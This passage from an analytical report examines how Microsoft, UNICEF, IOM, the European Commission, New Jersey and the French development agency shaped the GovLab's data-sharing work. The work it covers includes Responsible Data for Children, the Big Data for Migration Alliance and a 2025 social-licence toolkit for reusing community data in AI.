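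There is better evidence that Microsoft helped shape the content. In 2025 Burton Davis, a deputy general counsel at the company, wrote an opinion piece for the lab with Verhulst and Andrew Schroeder of Direct Relief, called "Data Commons: The Missing Infrastructure for Public Interest Artificial Intelligence". Verhulst has used the phrase "missing infrastructure" to promote the challenge. Microsoft was therefore supporting the work while one of its senior lawyers helped make the public argument for data commons.

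The timing of the turn to AI is more ambiguous. Microsoft was tying data to AI in 2020, and the GovLab did so prominently only later, which is what one would expect if the GovLab had gradually adopted its supporter's concerns. Yet the GovLab also took up AI in projects where it credits other organisations. It worked with the French Development Agency on how communities could set conditions on the reuse of their data in AI systems. The Luce Foundation supported its work on how to choose good questions for data and AI, which included a paper on the limitations of AI systems. (That support also suggests that foundation funding continued after the last dated grant, from 2021.)

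The GovLab's emphasis on community control is some evidence that it did not simply serve Microsoft. A developer who wanted as much data as possible, as cheaply as possible, would not choose a system in which Indigenous communities can refuse. But community control might also benefit Microsoft quite a lot, with few drawbacks. Davis said when the challenge began that the company wanted "well-performing and representative AI solutions", and for languages that hardly appear online, a community's consent may be the only way to get good data.

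Verhulst has also supported measures that companies would like less. In a May 2026 paper for the Centre for European Policy Studies, he recommended using Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms, such as Facebook, to give approved researchers access to data. If corporate support was meant to confine the GovLab to voluntary sharing, it did not stop Verhulst from recommending mandatory access. However, the paper did not come from the Open Data Policy Lab, and a better test would be whether the lab has ever recommended something that Microsoft opposed.

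Microsoft may have had more effect on which problems the GovLab worked on. The New Commons Challenge started from the view that AI lacks good data and that people should therefore pool more of it. The GovLab complained, when describing its work with the Luce Foundation, that data access and AI development were too "supply-driven", with too little thought about what society needed to know. But the third wave report, which the lab produced with Microsoft's support, had already asked publishers to start from demand, and the first stage of the 2025 blueprint did the same. It therefore does not seem that each supporter simply got the diagnosis it preferred.

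## What the projects with UN agencies and governments show

UNICEF, the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the European Commission, the State of New Jersey and the French development agency have all worked with the GovLab, but there is no known figure for what any of them paid it. Their part in the work is clearer. Some contributed staff or research, the French agency published a joint report, and in New Jersey the GovLab's director was also the state official in charge.

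### UNICEF and company data

On 31 May 2016 the GovLab and UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, announced an 18-month project with UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, to improve children's lives with data held by companies. According to The GovLab's *New Project* (2016), companies held much of the most useful data, such as phone records and online purchases, but there was little agreement on how to share it well. The GovLab would help the two UN bodies identify companies and design data collaboratives with them.

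UNICEF was therefore receiving advice, but the announcement doesn't say whether UNICEF paid for it. The GovLab's project page, *Data Collaboratives to Improve Children's Lives*, lists UNICEF and Omidyar Network as partners. Omidyar Network also funded the GovLab's data programme, so it may have covered some of the cost.

### Women's travel in Santiago

A study of how women travel in Santiago, Chile, shows what such a collaboration could involve. In September 2017, it was one of ten projects chosen from more than 125 proposals for an award from Data2X, according to The GovLab's *Gender and Urban Mobility* (2017). Data2X works on gaps in data about women and girls. It is part of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN but is separate from it. The award came with funding, according to Migration Data Portal's *Data2X Big Data and Gender Brief Series*, but the amount and how the partners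 divided it are unclear.

The researchers used call detail records, which phone companies keep for billing. Each record shows when a customer made a call and which antenna handled it, so many records together show roughly where the customer goes. The records probably came from Telefónica, the phone company whose research centre in Santiago was a partner. Another partner, DigitalGlobe, sells satellite images, and ISI Foundation's *Gender and Urban Mobility* mentions satellite data among the planned sources.

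Researchers in Italy seem to have done most of the analysis. *Gender gaps in urban mobility* (Gauvin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2019) had eight authors. Four, including both lead authors, worked at the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin. Two worked at the GovLab, and Leo Ferres had posts at both Telefónica and the Universidad del Desarrollo. The eighth worked at UNICEF, so the agency contributed at least one researcher as well as its name.

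The study covered 51 of Santiago's 52 neighbourhoods, according to The Living Library's *Gender Gaps in Urban Mobility*. Gauvin and colleagues found that women visited fewer different places than men and divided their time less evenly among them. According to Data2X's *Gender Gaps in Urban Mobility* (2019), women's radius of movement was about 1.1 km shorter than men's, and the gap between the sexes was wider among poorer people.

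The gap remained when the team compared men and women with similar phone use, such as only the most active users. They checked this because someone who makes more calls leaves more traces, so differences in phone use could have explained the gap. The result makes the finding more convincing, but phone records can't show why a woman stays close to home, for example whether she works nearby or can't afford the bus.

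The GovLab told Data2X that it ultimately wanted such findings to lead to better policies. It is unclear whether Santiago's transport planners ever used the findings. The researchers worked with anonymised records, which gives customers some privacy but no say in whether anyone reuses their data.

### Responsible Data for Children

In October 2019 the GovLab and UNICEF launched their next major project, Responsible Data for Children, a set of principles and tools to help organisations handle data about children safely. The GovLab said children need special care because they have less control over what happens to their data and because misuse can destroy their trust for life.

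Under the seven principles, work with children's data should be participatory, professionally accountable, people-centric, proportional, purpose-driven and protective of children's rights, and it should prevent harm at every stage from collection onwards. "Purpose-driven" and "proportional" mean roughly that an organisation should know why it needs a child's data and collect no more than that purpose requires. The tools turn the principles into questions that staff can ask about their own projects.

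UNICEF took an active part in Responsible Data for Children. According to UNICEF's *Behind the scenes of Responsible Data for Children*, the principles grew out of field visits, and UNICEF employees have helped to present the work and train others. UNICEF's *Data Governance Fit for Children* describes UNICEF as contributing its presence in 190 countries and the GovLab as contributing its knowledge of data governance. The GovLab also acknowledged Mila Romanoff of UN Global Pulse for commenting on an early draft of the principles. It is unknown whether UNICEF also paid the GovLab.

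Most of the known users are inside UNICEF or close to it. The Data for Children Collaborative with UNICEF wrote an ethical assessment, based on the principles, in which project teams consider how their work will affect children's lives. At a webinar in March 2022, Alessandra Fassio explained how the collaborative used the tools, according to its *Promoting & Practicing Responsible Data for Children*. The GovLab and UNICEF also published case studies of data systems in several countries. These accounts come from the tools' makers and users, not from outside evaluators, and they don't show whether any child's data became safer.

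UNICEF staff from different parts of the world also took tutorials, which Marine Ragnet described in *Tutorials on Responsible Data for Children (RD4C)*. Ragnet was one of the GovLab's trainers, and seems to be the Marine Collins Ragnet who co-leads the Malawi project that later won a New Commons award. If so, how the lab dealt with conflicts of interest in that competition matters more, though a past job at the GovLab is not evidence of favouritism.

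### The Big Data for Migration Alliance

The Big Data for Migration Alliance promotes the use of phone records, social media and similar data to understand migration. The GovLab's *Big Data For Migration* describes the alliance as "born from" the GovLab's own 100 Questions Initiative, in which experts and the public choose important questions that better data could answer. IOM and the European Commission give a different account of the alliance's origin.

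In November 2017, IOM's data centre in Berlin and the Commission's migration centre held a workshop in Ispra, Italy, at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Verhulst spoke there about data collaboratives, according to the European Commission's *Big Data and Alternative Data Sources on Migration* (2018). IOM and the Commission launched the alliance in Brussels on 25 June 2018. Their launch announcement, IOM's *Harnessing New Data Sources Responsibly For Effective Migration Policy*, names the two as conveners and doesn't mention the GovLab. But in it they promise a network of "data stewards", so the GovLab's ideas may have reached the alliance before the GovLab joined.

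The GovLab joined publicly in June 2020, when it began hosting the alliance's website, according to NYU Tandon's *Global collaboration on human migration launches digital hub* (2020). By then the 100 Questions Initiative had given the alliance a list of priorities, which may be what the GovLab meant by "born from". IOM thanked the Swiss foreign ministry for supporting the website, but it is unclear whether the GovLab received any of that support. IOM has since listed the GovLab as the third convener.

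The two founders brought migration research and contacts with governments, while the GovLab contributed more to choosing questions and designing partnerships to answer them. At the launch, the founders presented estimates of how many migrants live in EU countries, based on the number of users that Facebook's advertising platform classed as "expats". Some groups use Facebook more than others, so the researchers adjusted for factors including age, gender and country of origin. Their first estimates broadly matched official statistics.

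That approach shaped the alliance's first "studio", a workshop on West Africa with more than 40 participants. They designed data collaboratives to answer three questions, including how many people were crossing borders in the region, by age and sex. The Migration Data Portal reported their main recommendations, which included more support for local organisations and clearer business models for companies that share data.

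In November 2021 the alliance issued a call to action with the African Union and announced a joint programme to train people in Africa to work with migration data. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, which later supported The Data Tank, hosted the event in Berlin, according to IOM's *Big Data for Migration Alliance Launches Call to Harness Responsible Data Innovation*. The alliance's later outputs included a handbook for policymakers, published by IOM, and a collection of over 80 examples of forecasting and planning for migration, announced in The Living Library's *Repository of 80+ real-life examples of how to anticipate migration*.

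Better forecasts could help a country prepare housing for new arrivals, but could also help it keep people out. The programme for the 2017 workshop listed Frontex, the EU's border agency, among the participants in the final discussion. The alliance promised to use anonymised data, but this would not solve the problem, because border guards can use data to decide which routes to watch without knowing anyone's name. Participants in the West Africa workshop recognised part of the danger and asked for an ethical framework that would cover risks to whole groups.

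The alliance still seems to exist, though it is hard to tell how active it is. IOM described it in the present tense in November 2025. That year an editorial for *Anticipatory Methods in Migration Policy*, a special issue of the journal *Data & Policy*, praised it as a community where practitioners could share lessons, but Verhulst had contributed to the editorial. The GovLab's *Paving the Path* (2024) lists IOM and the Commission as partners. The GovLab's review of 2025 names neither, although its list ends with "many others".

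### New Jersey and InnovateUS

New Jersey created the post of chief innovation officer in 2018, and Noveck took it while still running the GovLab, as NYU Tandon's *6 lessons cities can learn from New Jersey's cutting-edge innovation team* describes. On 17 June 2019 Governor Phil Murphy launched the Innovation Skills Accelerator, a free online course for public officials. The course would teach them to use new technology and data and to draw on what residents know, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Governor Murphy Launches Innovation Skills Accelerator Training Program to Promote Innovation* (2019).

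The GovLab built the course with the state of New Jersey, according to its *Innovation Skills Accelerator*. The course consists of videos, readings, self-assessments and interviews with people who have changed how their governments work. Results for America (2021), a non-profit that tracks how governments use evidence, credits the state's innovation office with the launch and doesn't mention the GovLab.

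Noveck was responsible for innovation in New Jersey's government while also heading the GovLab, which wrote the course. The course also fits Noveck's long-standing interest in getting officials to use outside expertise, so it would be misleading to count it as a case of a government steering the GovLab. It is unknown whether the state paid the GovLab, which matters more than usual because Noveck had a leading role on both sides.

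InnovateUS offers similar training across the country. The clearest link is the course itself, which InnovateUS used one summer, along with live workshops, to train 1,600 interns across the federal government. One version of its "About" page credits a GovLab team, while another credits both the GovLab and Northeastern's Burnes Center. Since that summer, InnovateUS has added lessons on AI, and it claims learners from more than 100 government agencies. These figures show a wide reach, but they don't measure whether officials worked differently afterwards.

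Its known funders are not governments. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the GovLab a grant to help several states build up their digital skills and infrastructure through InnovateUS. Google.org has supported it too, as Noveck wrote on Google's blog in *Google.org support to train more government workers in digital skills*. Google sells technology to governments and would presumably like officials to be comfortable with it. InnovateUS says it has "full and sole control" over its course content. That is a sensible policy, but an outsider would have to compare the courses with the sponsors' interests to test this claim.

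### The French agency and the social licence

The French development agency, Agence Française de Développement (AFD), helped produce the GovLab's 2025 report on social licences for data reuse in AI, *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (Verhulst, Zable and colleagues). Peter Addo of AFD co-wrote the report, and the agency published it in its own series. He and his co-authors thank other AFD employees for "support and expert guidance". AFD therefore funded the work at least in kind, through its employees' time and its publishing. *Calling upon Peer Reviewers for New Report and Toolkit* (Zahuranec, Zable and Verhulst) also credits the agency's support, but neither document mentions a sum.

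The report starts from the weaknesses of individual consent, which people usually give once, before anyone knows all the ways an AI developer might use their data. Consent also works badly for data about a whole group, such as a village's water quality or a people's language. Verhulst and colleagues want to keep consent but add a social licence, whose conditions the community can revise.

The process has three phases. First, the organisation that wants the data finds out who would be affected and who can legitimately speak for them. A facilitator then takes those people through a questionnaire about why anyone would use the data, what data they would use, who would have access, and how, when and where they would use it.

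The second phase turns the answers into a contract, and the report supplies sample clauses. The organisation could use the data only for the agreed purpose and would need separate approval to train an AI model on it. It would have to log every access, let the community inspect the logs, and share any commercial income with the community. Disputes would go to local mediation, then binding arbitration and, if necessary, a court in a jurisdiction the community chose.

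In one of the report's fictional examples, a start-up wants recordings and texts in an African Indigenous language for its translation software. The community keeps the data in its own archive and puts certain prayers and ceremonial songs off limits. The start-up must get approval before its models generate new text in the language, and must put profits from the data into language preservation. A committee of elders, teachers and others audits it every year.

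Enforcement, the third phase, is the weak point. The report suggests measures such as community oversight boards, certification and software that cuts off access when someone breaks the rules, but it says the toolkit doesn't yet include direct ways to monitor compliance. The sample contract gives the community a right to audit, but a village would need lawyers and engineers to make much use of it.

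The deletion clauses look especially hard to enforce. They require the organisation to delete or return "derivatives" of the data, including AI models, when the agreement ends. A company might agree to this for a small model trained on one language, but it would probably not destroy a large general model because one of its thousands of sources withdrew.

Mining companies took up the idea of a social licence in the 1990s after a series of dam failures in the Philippines, and critics have accused companies of using it to improve their image and avoid stricter regulation. Verhulst and colleagues discuss this criticism at length and propose to address it by putting the community's terms into enforceable agreements. The lack of a tested enforcement method is therefore a serious gap.

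The toolkit is based on a literature review, two workshops with experts and comments from 13 reviewers. It recommends pilot projects to find out what works. A later facilitator's guide on the International Network for Digital Self-Determination's website covers only the first phase, according to The Living Library.

### From access to protection

Public partners may have moved the GovLab from promoting access to data towards protecting people, but the order of its projects does not prove that they did. In 2016 it was helping UNICEF get data from companies, by 2019 it was writing principles to protect children, and in 2025 it published a contract that would let communities refuse to have AI trained on their data. UNICEF and AFD both work with vulnerable people, so they had good reason to want this change.

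However, the GovLab was interested in protection from early on. The 2016 announcement with UNICEF already mentioned threats to privacy and promised frameworks for sharing data responsibly. In its 2017 grant, Hewlett asked for help in weighing the risks of data sharing, two years before the launch of Responsible Data for Children. UNICEF therefore can't have introduced the GovLab to the subject, but it probably led the group to work out what responsible use means for children. The field visits behind the principles would have been difficult without UNICEF.

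AFD's influence on the idea of a social licence was probably smaller. In 2020 the GovLab ran the Data Assembly, which asked New Yorkers how they thought data should be reused during the pandemic. That August, Verhulst co-wrote an article on the need for new ways to establish a social licence. AFD's first report on the subject came out in 2024, and Verhulst, Sandor and colleagues at The Data Tank, not the GovLab, wrote it with Addo. AFD may have had more influence on the focus on poorer countries and the decision to produce tools that development agencies could use.

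The bigger change was in who would decide. In 2016 the GovLab expected companies and international organisations to weigh the benefits of sharing data against the risks. By 2025 it wanted the people described in the data to set the terms, which is a much stronger protection, at least in principle.

The GovLab continued to pursue access to data. In their review of 2025, Zahuranec and colleagues wanted to move beyond "narrow notions of openness" towards access that would be "systematic, sustainable, and responsible by design". That year the group also ran the New Commons Challenge, which aimed to make more data available for AI. Verhulst and colleagues acknowledge in the social licence report that giving communities control over their data can conflict with this aim, because they may decide not to share it.
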